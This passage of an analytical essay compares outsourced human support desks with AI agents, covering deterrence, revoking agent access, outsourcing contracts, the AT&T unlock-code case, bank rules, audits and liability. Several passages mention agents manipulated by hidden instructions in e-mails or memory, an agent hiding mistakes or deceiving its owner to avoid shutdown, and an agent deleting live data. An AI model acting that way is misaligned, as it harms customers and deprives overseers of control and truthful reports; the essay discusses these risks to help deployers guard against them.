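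Deterrence also has limits with people. The two arrested in the October case were Americans accused of helping the scheme from inside the United States. A worker in North Korea or China has much less to fear from an American court. The $3 million in the October case is about 0.4% of the revenue the Treasury estimates for 2024 alone. Clients with offshore providers have long had to depend on foreign police to make the threat of prison credible.

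An agent also lacks some of the weaknesses that criminals exploit in people. The FBI says North Korean teams look for Americans under financial stress to help them. The bribes alleged in the Coinbase case were large compared with the workers' wages. An agent has no salary to compare with a bribe and no debts to pay off, and Martin and Mercer add that it doesn't hold grievances against its manager. Criminals can still manipulate it with text, which costs them less than a bribe.

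If a version of a model has a dangerous fault, the deployer can also take every copy out of service at once, whereas an employer who dismisses one dishonest worker may still employ others who would steal. But withdrawing every copy stops the whole support desk, unless the deployer has kept an older version that passed its tests or enough people to take over.

Developers have an equivalent of suspension and retraining. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, tightened the isolation and monitoring of its systems, and strengthened its alignment training. These measures may make later models behave better, but they don't deter the copies already running, because those copies lose nothing by them.

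A threat of withdrawal could even backfire. If an agent can reach its objective only by staying in service, the threat gives it a reason to hide its mistakes. An agent would not need self-awareness to deceive its owner in order to avoid shutdown. Martin and Mercer thought in 2025 that a model was unlikely to turn hostile just because its owner planned to retire it, since models were not self-aware, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have since warned of such deception. A deployer has nothing to gain by announcing a withdrawal in text the agent will read.

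The people around the agent still respond to consequences. Martin and Mercer suggest persuading outside attackers that any attempt to manipulate an organisation's AI will fail and become public. An engineer who gives an agent far too much access can lose her job, and a client can bring claims against the firm that supplied the agent.

### Removing an agent's access

Closing a person's accounts doesn't erase what she remembers, as the Pune thefts showed. A North Korean worker may leave with months of screen recordings, and the FBI reports that some of these workers extort their victims.

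Martin and Mercer list exit procedures among the controls for people but not among those for AI. They find it less plausible that an AI could keep doing harm after it is removed. This is reasonable if the removal is complete, but deleting an agent's account may leave some of its credentials, stored memory or running copies in place.

The deployer should revoke the agent's credentials first, because this can stop further harm even while copies of the agent are still running. This includes any credentials the agent could have found for itself, like the token at PocketOS. Some tokens stay valid until they expire, even after the account behind them closes, so short-lived tokens make removal more reliable.

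An agent's stored memory may contain customers' details or an attacker's hidden instructions, and any replacement agent that inherits the memory will inherit those too. Investigators may need the memory, so the deployer should save a copy where no agent can read it before deleting the original. The deployer should also ask the model developer how long it keeps the text that the agent sent to its servers.

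To stop an agent's running copies, the deployer needs a list of the copies, their scheduled tasks and any other agents they started. OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Even if a deployer could stop its agents that fast, 100 copies each reading one record a second could read 3,500 records before they stopped.

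Even after every copy of a deployer's agent has stopped, the model stays on the developer's servers and continues to run other companies' agents. The deployer can check whether it has removed its agent's access by sending a harmless request with each old credential. If any system still accepts a credential, the removal is not finished.

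## Contracts, audits and liability

Removing a dishonest worker or a faulty agent does not repay anyone who lost money. An outsourcing contract sets out how the provider will prevent losses, how the client can check, and who pays if prevention fails. A company that replaces its provider with an AI agent loses that contract and usually gets a model developer's standard terms instead, under which the developer takes on much less of the risk.

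### What an outsourcing contract covers

Suppose a retailer pays a provider $10 million a year to run its support desk, and one of the provider's workers sells the records of 50,000 customers. That breach would involve most of the important clauses in their contract.

The security duties in the contract require the provider to check its workers' backgrounds, give each of them a named account and keep phones off the work floor. Remote work needs more detailed terms. Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations for Service Providers*, a guide from an American law firm, advises clients to specify whether staff may work from hotels or coffee shops, who else may use their network, and whether they may download or print anything. If the contract bans work in coffee shops and the worker copied the records in one, the retailer can show a breach without proving that a manager was careless.

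A right to audit lets the client inspect the provider's controls, for example by visiting the work floor, reading the access logs or phoning the help desk to see whether workers follow the procedure. Clorox says Cognizant assured it that help-desk workers were verifying callers, but a few test calls would have been better evidence.

The contract also sets a deadline for the provider to tell the client about a breach, often one to three days after discovering it. The client needs to know quickly because it has its own deadlines. EU data protection law, for example, gives a company 72 hours to notify its regulator of most breaches.

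Limits on subcontracting require the provider to get the client's consent before passing work to another firm, and to impose the same duties on that firm. Without these limits, the retailer might learn that the thief worked for a company it had never heard of.

An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, such as customers' claims and the cost of notifying them. A liability cap limits the total the provider must pay. If the theft costs the retailer $15 million and the cap is one year's fees of $10 million, the provider pays $10 million and the retailer bears the other $5 million. Contracts often set a higher cap for data breaches, and many set none for fraud or gross negligence, which is why being able to argue gross negligence matters so much to Clorox.

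The exit clause lets the retailer end the contract, get its data back and have the provider help move the work elsewhere. Without it, the retailer may have to keep a provider it no longer trusts because nobody else is ready to answer its phones.

### Unlock codes at AT&T

A contract can divide a loss between client and provider, but it does not reduce what the client owes its customers and regulators. In April 2015 the American telephone company AT&T agreed to pay a $25 million penalty over data thefts at call centres in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines. AT&T's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), published its findings with the settlement.

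According to the FCC's *In the Matter of AT&T Services, Inc* (2015), three workers at a Mexican provider opened 68,701 customers' accounts without authorization over 168 days. They wanted names and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, which AT&T's website accepted as proof when somebody requested a code to unlock a phone. The stolen details of 51,422 customers were used in 290,803 unlock requests. At least two call-centre workers confessed to selling data to a buyer they knew as "El Pelon". AT&T later found that workers in Colombia and the Philippines had opened about 211,000 more accounts to get unlock codes.

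The Mexican workers used AT&T's own systems, under AT&T's security measures, and the FCC found that those measures failed to prevent the theft or detect it in time. AT&T had received a warning in December 2012, when one of its employees became suspicious of a worker at the same call centre, and the centre dismissed that worker for looking up customer accounts without leaving a note in the record. If the later thieves also left no notes, an automatic check for such lookups might have caught them well before the end of the four months they spent looking up more than 11,000 accounts a month.

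For the purposes of the settlement, AT&T did not contest that it had broken the rules on protecting customers' data and reporting breaches. It began investigating on April 3, 2014, but did not notify the Secret Service and the FBI until May 20. The rules require a company to notify them within seven business days of reasonably determining that a breach has occurred.

The settlement required AT&T to choose its vendors carefully, bind them by contract to protect data, monitor them, and penalize those that fell short, if necessary by ending the relationship. AT&T also had to "request, and where permitted by contract require" that vendors train their staff. This wording allows for existing contracts that gave AT&T no right to require training. A client that leaves a duty out of a contract may therefore be unable to impose it, even when its regulator wants it to.

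AT&T's most effective remedy did not depend on its vendors. In December 2014 the company stopped asking for information from customer records before issuing unlock codes, so there was no longer any reason to steal that information to get a code.

The FCC took a similar course three months later in *In the Matter of TerraCom, Inc., and YourTel America, Inc* (2015), after investigating the two telephone companies over applicants' personal data that their vendor had stored.

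### A person removed, a firm retained

Clients can also punish a failure without ending the contract. On October 5, 2026, the FBI removed a contractor after hackers obtained sensitive personal details of thousands of its employees. *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026) quotes the FBI's cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, as saying the contractor had failed to install a security patch "explicitly issued to secure the platform".

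The contractor here was a person rather than a firm. Two sources told Winter and Satter that the platform was PeopleSoft, Oracle's human resources software, and that the consulting firm Accenture managed it. Accenture said it would continue to support the FBI and did not answer questions about the contractor. Neither the FBI nor Accenture has said whether Accenture paid a penalty.

The removal may encourage other contractors to install patches on time. A regular scan that reported missing patches to the FBI would have protected the bureau's employees better, since it would not have depended on one person. If an AI agent had missed the patch, removing one copy would have achieved nothing, because the other copies are identical.

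### Rules for banks

Financial regulators dictate the important clauses in outsourcing contracts. Under *SYSC 8 Outsourcing*, part of the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm that outsources a critical or important function "remains fully responsible" for its legal obligations. The firm must keep the right to inspect the provider's books and premises, and the provider may subcontract only with the firm's written consent. The provider must disclose any development that could seriously affect its work. The firm must also be able to end the arrangement immediately when its clients' interests require it, and then keep the service running by moving it to another provider or doing the work itself.

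The firm must also keep enough expertise to supervise the work, which could be hard with agents. If a bank replaces its whole complaints team with agents, after a few years it may employ nobody who can tell that an agent is rejecting valid complaints.

A function is critical or important if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance, finances or continuity of business. For many investment firms, the rules exclude standardised services, such as price feeds, from this category. A firm might argue that a model sold to everybody on the same terms is a standardised service. That argument is weak if an agent built on the model decides which customers get their money back, because the firm has handed over a decision as well as buying software.

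The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets similar rules for the computing services that financial firms buy. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, says firms remain fully responsible for their DORA duties and cannot delegate them. For critical or important functions, contracts must give the firm and its supervisors "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Suppliers must also cooperate when the firm hires testers to attack its systems as criminals would, according to the copy of Article 30 published by Springlex (2022).

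A question submitted to EIOPA called DORA's "unrestricted" wording "very troublesome". A developer with hundreds of bank customers can hardly let each one search servers that also hold the others' data. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, DORA allows the parties to agree on other forms of assurance. In practice, they often rely on an auditor's report.

European supervisors can also inspect a critical supplier themselves. They may demand documents, enter its premises and seal its records. The supplier pays for this oversight and has 60 days to accept their recommendations or explain why it will not. If the risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using the service. The threat of losing many banks at once gives a supplier more reason to act than a complaint from one bank. The first list of critical suppliers, published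 in November 2025, includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, through which many companies also use AI models.

### What an audit report covers

Most clients cannot inspect every supplier, so they ask for evidence from an independent assessor. Three kinds are common in outsourcing:

- **SOC 2** is a report by an accounting firm on a supplier's controls. It always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report judges whether the controls had a suitable design on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.
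- **ISO 27001** is an international standard for managing information security. The assessor checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility and corrects failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.
- **PCI DSS** is the card industry's security standard. It sets detailed technical rules, for example on encryption and access, for systems that handle payment card data. Companies confirm their compliance each year, and large ones need an outside assessor.

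The supplier largely decides what a SOC 2 report or ISO certificate covers. A certificate for a provider's data centre may be accurate but irrelevant to the work floor where staff read the records. A PCI DSS assessment of a payment system would not cover the Social Security digits stolen from AT&T. A careful client therefore reads the scope before the auditor's conclusion.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a provider fails to close 2% of departing workers' accounts on time, and the auditor examines 25 departures. The chance that the auditor finds no late closures is 0.98^25, or about 60%. Even if every account were closed on time, this check would not detect a current worker who misuses the access her job gives her.

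Agents widen this gap. A SOC 2 report on a model developer can give a deployer useful evidence about who can access the developer's servers and how the developer protects customers' text, but it does not measure how often the model obeys an instruction hidden in an e-mail. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages its AI systems, but the certificate does not describe how a particular model behaves with a particular set of tools.

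### Auditing a model that changes

An auditor's report describes the past. A SOC 2 report on the year to September may arrive in November, and the client may rely on it until the following autumn. This delay is usually tolerable with a human provider, because workers leave a few at a time and the lockers, badge readers and procedures stay. But a model update can change every copy of an agent in one day, so an audit or test from the day before describes a model the deployer no longer uses.

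Asking for a fixed version of the model, known as version pinning, helps only until the developer retires that version. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. A deployer that spends 15 days of that trialling a new version on live tickets has about six weeks left to rerun its other tests and fix any problems they reveal. A team that doesn't see the notice until the last week will have to skip most of this work.

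The developer may still change the filters around a pinned model. A pinned model also misses improvements, including better resistance to prompt injection.

Repeated tests can catch changes that nobody announced. Suppose the agent normally mishandles 0.1% of test tickets, and a change raises this to 2%. Each night, software gives the agent 200 new test tickets and raises an alarm after two or more failures. If the tests are independent, the alarm has a 91% chance of going off on the first night after the change. Before the change, there is a false alarm on just under 2% of nights, or about six times a year. Raising the alarm after a single failure would increase the chance of catching the change on the first night to 98%, but would also cause false alarms on 18% of ordinary nights.

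This test would probably miss a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, which means 20 more failures a day at 20,000 tickets a day. The deployer would need many more test tickets to detect it. The deployer can also ask for contract terms that reduce the guesswork in testing. These could require the developer to name the exact version it will supply, announce changes to the filters as well as the model, run the old and new versions side by side for a time, and share any serious faults it discovers.

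### A model developer's terms

Standard terms for AI models offer less than a negotiated outsourcing contract on most points. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* gives customers access to audit reports, including SOC 2 Type II reports. The company also promises to e-mail customers when it changes documents such as its commercial terms, usage policy or data processing agreement, but this promise doesn't cover changes in the models' behaviour.

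The best-known indemnity is narrow. The lawyer Jonathan Mollod reports in *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers* that terms effective from January 2024 committed Anthropic to defend paying business customers against claims that their authorised use of its models infringed copyright, patents or other intellectual property. That helps a publisher whose agent reproduces a photographer's picture, but it would not cover a bank whose agent e-mails one customer's statement to another.

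Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make customers responsible for the fees their accounts incur, unless the parties agree otherwise. If a support agent gets stuck in a loop overnight and calls the model a million times, the deployer would normally have to pay for those calls.

Business software companies usually disclaim any promise that their product will work without errors, and cap their liability at about a year's fees. Model developers' standard terms have generally followed this pattern, though a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

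| Term | Negotiated outsourcing contract | Model developer's standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Client can inspect records, procedures and often premises | Client can read reports by the developer's auditors |
| Notice of changes | Provider reports new subcontractors, sites and key staff | Developer announces new legal terms and model retirements |
| Warranties | Provider promises competent staff who follow the client's procedures | Few promises about what the model will do |
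| Indemnity | Often covers customers' claims after a data breach | Mainly covers intellectual property claims |
| Liability cap | Often one or more years' fees, and higher for data breaches | Often one year's fees |

Even the same cap of one year's fees protects the client less when an agent does the work, because the fees are lower. Suppose the retailer's desk handles 20,000 tickets a day and the model costs five cents per ticket. The retailer then pays the developer $365,000 a year, compared with the $10 million it used to pay the provider. If a fault in the model leaks 50,000 records and the loss is again $15 million, the cap limits the developer's share to $365,000, or 2.4% of the loss.

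Developers can reasonably reply that, at five cents a ticket, they cannot insure every customer against a $15 million loss, and that they do not decide how many records an agent can open. The deployer can limit that loss at little cost through permissions and rate limits. This is a good reason for the deployer to bear much of the risk of how it uses a model, but not the risk of a fault that only the developer knew about.

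### Whether an agent can be liable

An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and it owns nothing it could use to pay damages. The law of agency does not change this, because it deals with people who act on behalf of somebody else, the principal.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how agency law handles vague instructions. A person told to send a document by overnight mail has implied authority to choose the courier, because she can reasonably understand the task to include that choice. If her limit is $100 and she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself. Her duty of loyalty also requires her to act only for the principal's benefit.

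Software agents only partly resemble human agents. Like a human, a support agent told to resolve a complaint has to work out what its instructions allow, but if it refunds $150 against a limit of $100, the deployer cannot recover the extra $50 from it. Its loyalty is also less certain. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the agent's supplier has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would have breached her duty of loyalty. A deployer can replace some of that protection with a contract term that bars its supplier from taking payments to influence what the agent does.

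### The deployer's liability

The deployer can be sued, and early decisions suggest that it cannot easily blame its software. Riedl and Desai mention an Air Canada chatbot that offered a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow discounts after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

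In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, a company would find it harder to deny responsibility for an agent that issues refunds, since the company gave it that power.

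A California statute bars a similar defence. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the AI was not the cause, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under such a rule, Moffatt would still get his discount, because it was plausible, but a customer who talked an agent into selling him a new car for $1 would probably not get the car.

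### The developer's liability

A deployer that has compensated its customers can claim that money from the developer under their contract, but only up to the liability cap and only for losses the contract doesn't exclude. An injured customer has no contract with the developer, so she has to rely on general law. She can try to prove that the developer was careless, which is difficult if the evidence consists of training records she has never seen.

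The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control, and cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

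The directive covers fewer support-desk failures than this suggests. Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they do not use for work. A customer may have a claim under the directive if an agent deletes her family photographs, but not if it sends her savings to a thief, because purely financial losses are not covered. A company in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of a deleted business database. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's own law.

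### Whether victims and clients get paid

People who see no serious gap in the law argue that there is always a company behind the agent that chose to use it, profits from it, and can buy insurance. On this view, the chatbot's lack of money makes no difference to Moffatt, because Air Canada can pay. Likewise, an outsourcing client that cannot collect damages from a call-centre worker earning $500 a month is hardly worse off when the worker is a program.

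Reed and colleagues are less confident, for reasons of knowledge and control. The developer doesn't know how a bank will use the model, and the bank doesn't know the model's weaknesses, partly because suppliers keep them confidential. Some dangers arise only when several suppliers' products interact, so nobody knows about them in advance. People are usually legally responsible for their agents and machines only where they could foresee a risk and failed to take precautions. Reed and colleagues cite one legal scholar's argument that many AI errors are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable. They also quote the FCA's warning, in a 2026 review, of a "potential gap" in identifying who is responsible for decisions that AI makes. Microsoft, which sells AI models and cloud services, funded the research, though Reed and colleagues argue for extending regulation to suppliers.

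A deployer's argument that it could not have foreseen the harm is weaker for ordinary support work than for wholly new uses. Courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. After the thefts of Instagram accounts and the deletion at PocketOS, a deployer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent resetting the wrong password or deleting live data. The argument is stronger when an agent with narrow permissions causes harm through a fault that the developer hid or never discovered.

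Even a clear winner in court may not get paid, because the deployer may be a small company with few assets. Other people may never win or even file a claim. A customer whose address leaked may be unable to prove any loss, and few people will go to a tribunal over C$650. Insurance would help, but in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers have a particular reason to be cautious, because a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of companies in the same week, whereas car accidents are spread across drivers and days. Some insurers see a market instead, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools. A deployer needs to read its policy before it gives an agent access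 to accounts, because the liability cover it bought for its human staff may not extend to the agent.

The gap is therefore larger for deployers than for their customers. A customer with a provable loss can usually claim against a solvent deployer. The deployer may then recover almost nothing from the developer, even when the fault lay in the model. It could have recovered part of that loss from a human provider.

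### Bargaining through regulated buyers

Regulators could narrow this gap by requiring the companies they supervise to insist on better terms. A single retailer has little power over a developer that sells the same model to everybody. But if every bank in Europe could buy only from developers that announce model changes, report serious faults and accept outside tests, a developer that refused would lose them all as customers. DORA already works this way for computing services. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible, but assign more responsibility to suppliers according to what they contribute to a risk, what they know about it and what they could do to prevent it.

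*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes demands spreading along supply chains in the same way. European customers who must comply with the EU's AI law pass its requirements to foreign suppliers through questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses, incident notices and indemnities. A credit-scoring company in Nairobi may therefore have to produce evidence of its testing even if it is unclear whether the law applies to it. The analysis is based on documents and invented business scenarios from four African countries, so it offers no evidence that these clauses make AI systems safer.

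Contract demands can burden small suppliers, which may lack the lawyers and records that a multinational has. Okoro and Radeljić ask European clients to keep their demands proportionate. Clauses also fail if they require a provider to disclose information that its own supplier will not release. For example, a provider that builds its support agent on another company's model cannot vouch for how that model was trained, but might sign a warranty anyway to win the contract.

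Buyers also have less power because there are so few developers. The FCA's *SYSC 13.9 Outsourcing* tells firms to consider what happens if several of them use the same provider. Most agents run on three model families, so if a regulator ordered banks to leave one developer, they would all have to move to the remaining two. The threat of such an order is credible only if the banks have already tested a replacement.

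Minimum terms would also have to address the liability cap, since a right to information does not cover the losses from a breach. A regulator could require the cap to rise with the number of customers whose records an agent can open, regardless of the fees. The developer would then charge more for an agent with access to a million accounts than for one that can open only the account of the customer who wrote in, which would give the deployer a financial reason to narrow the agent's permissions.
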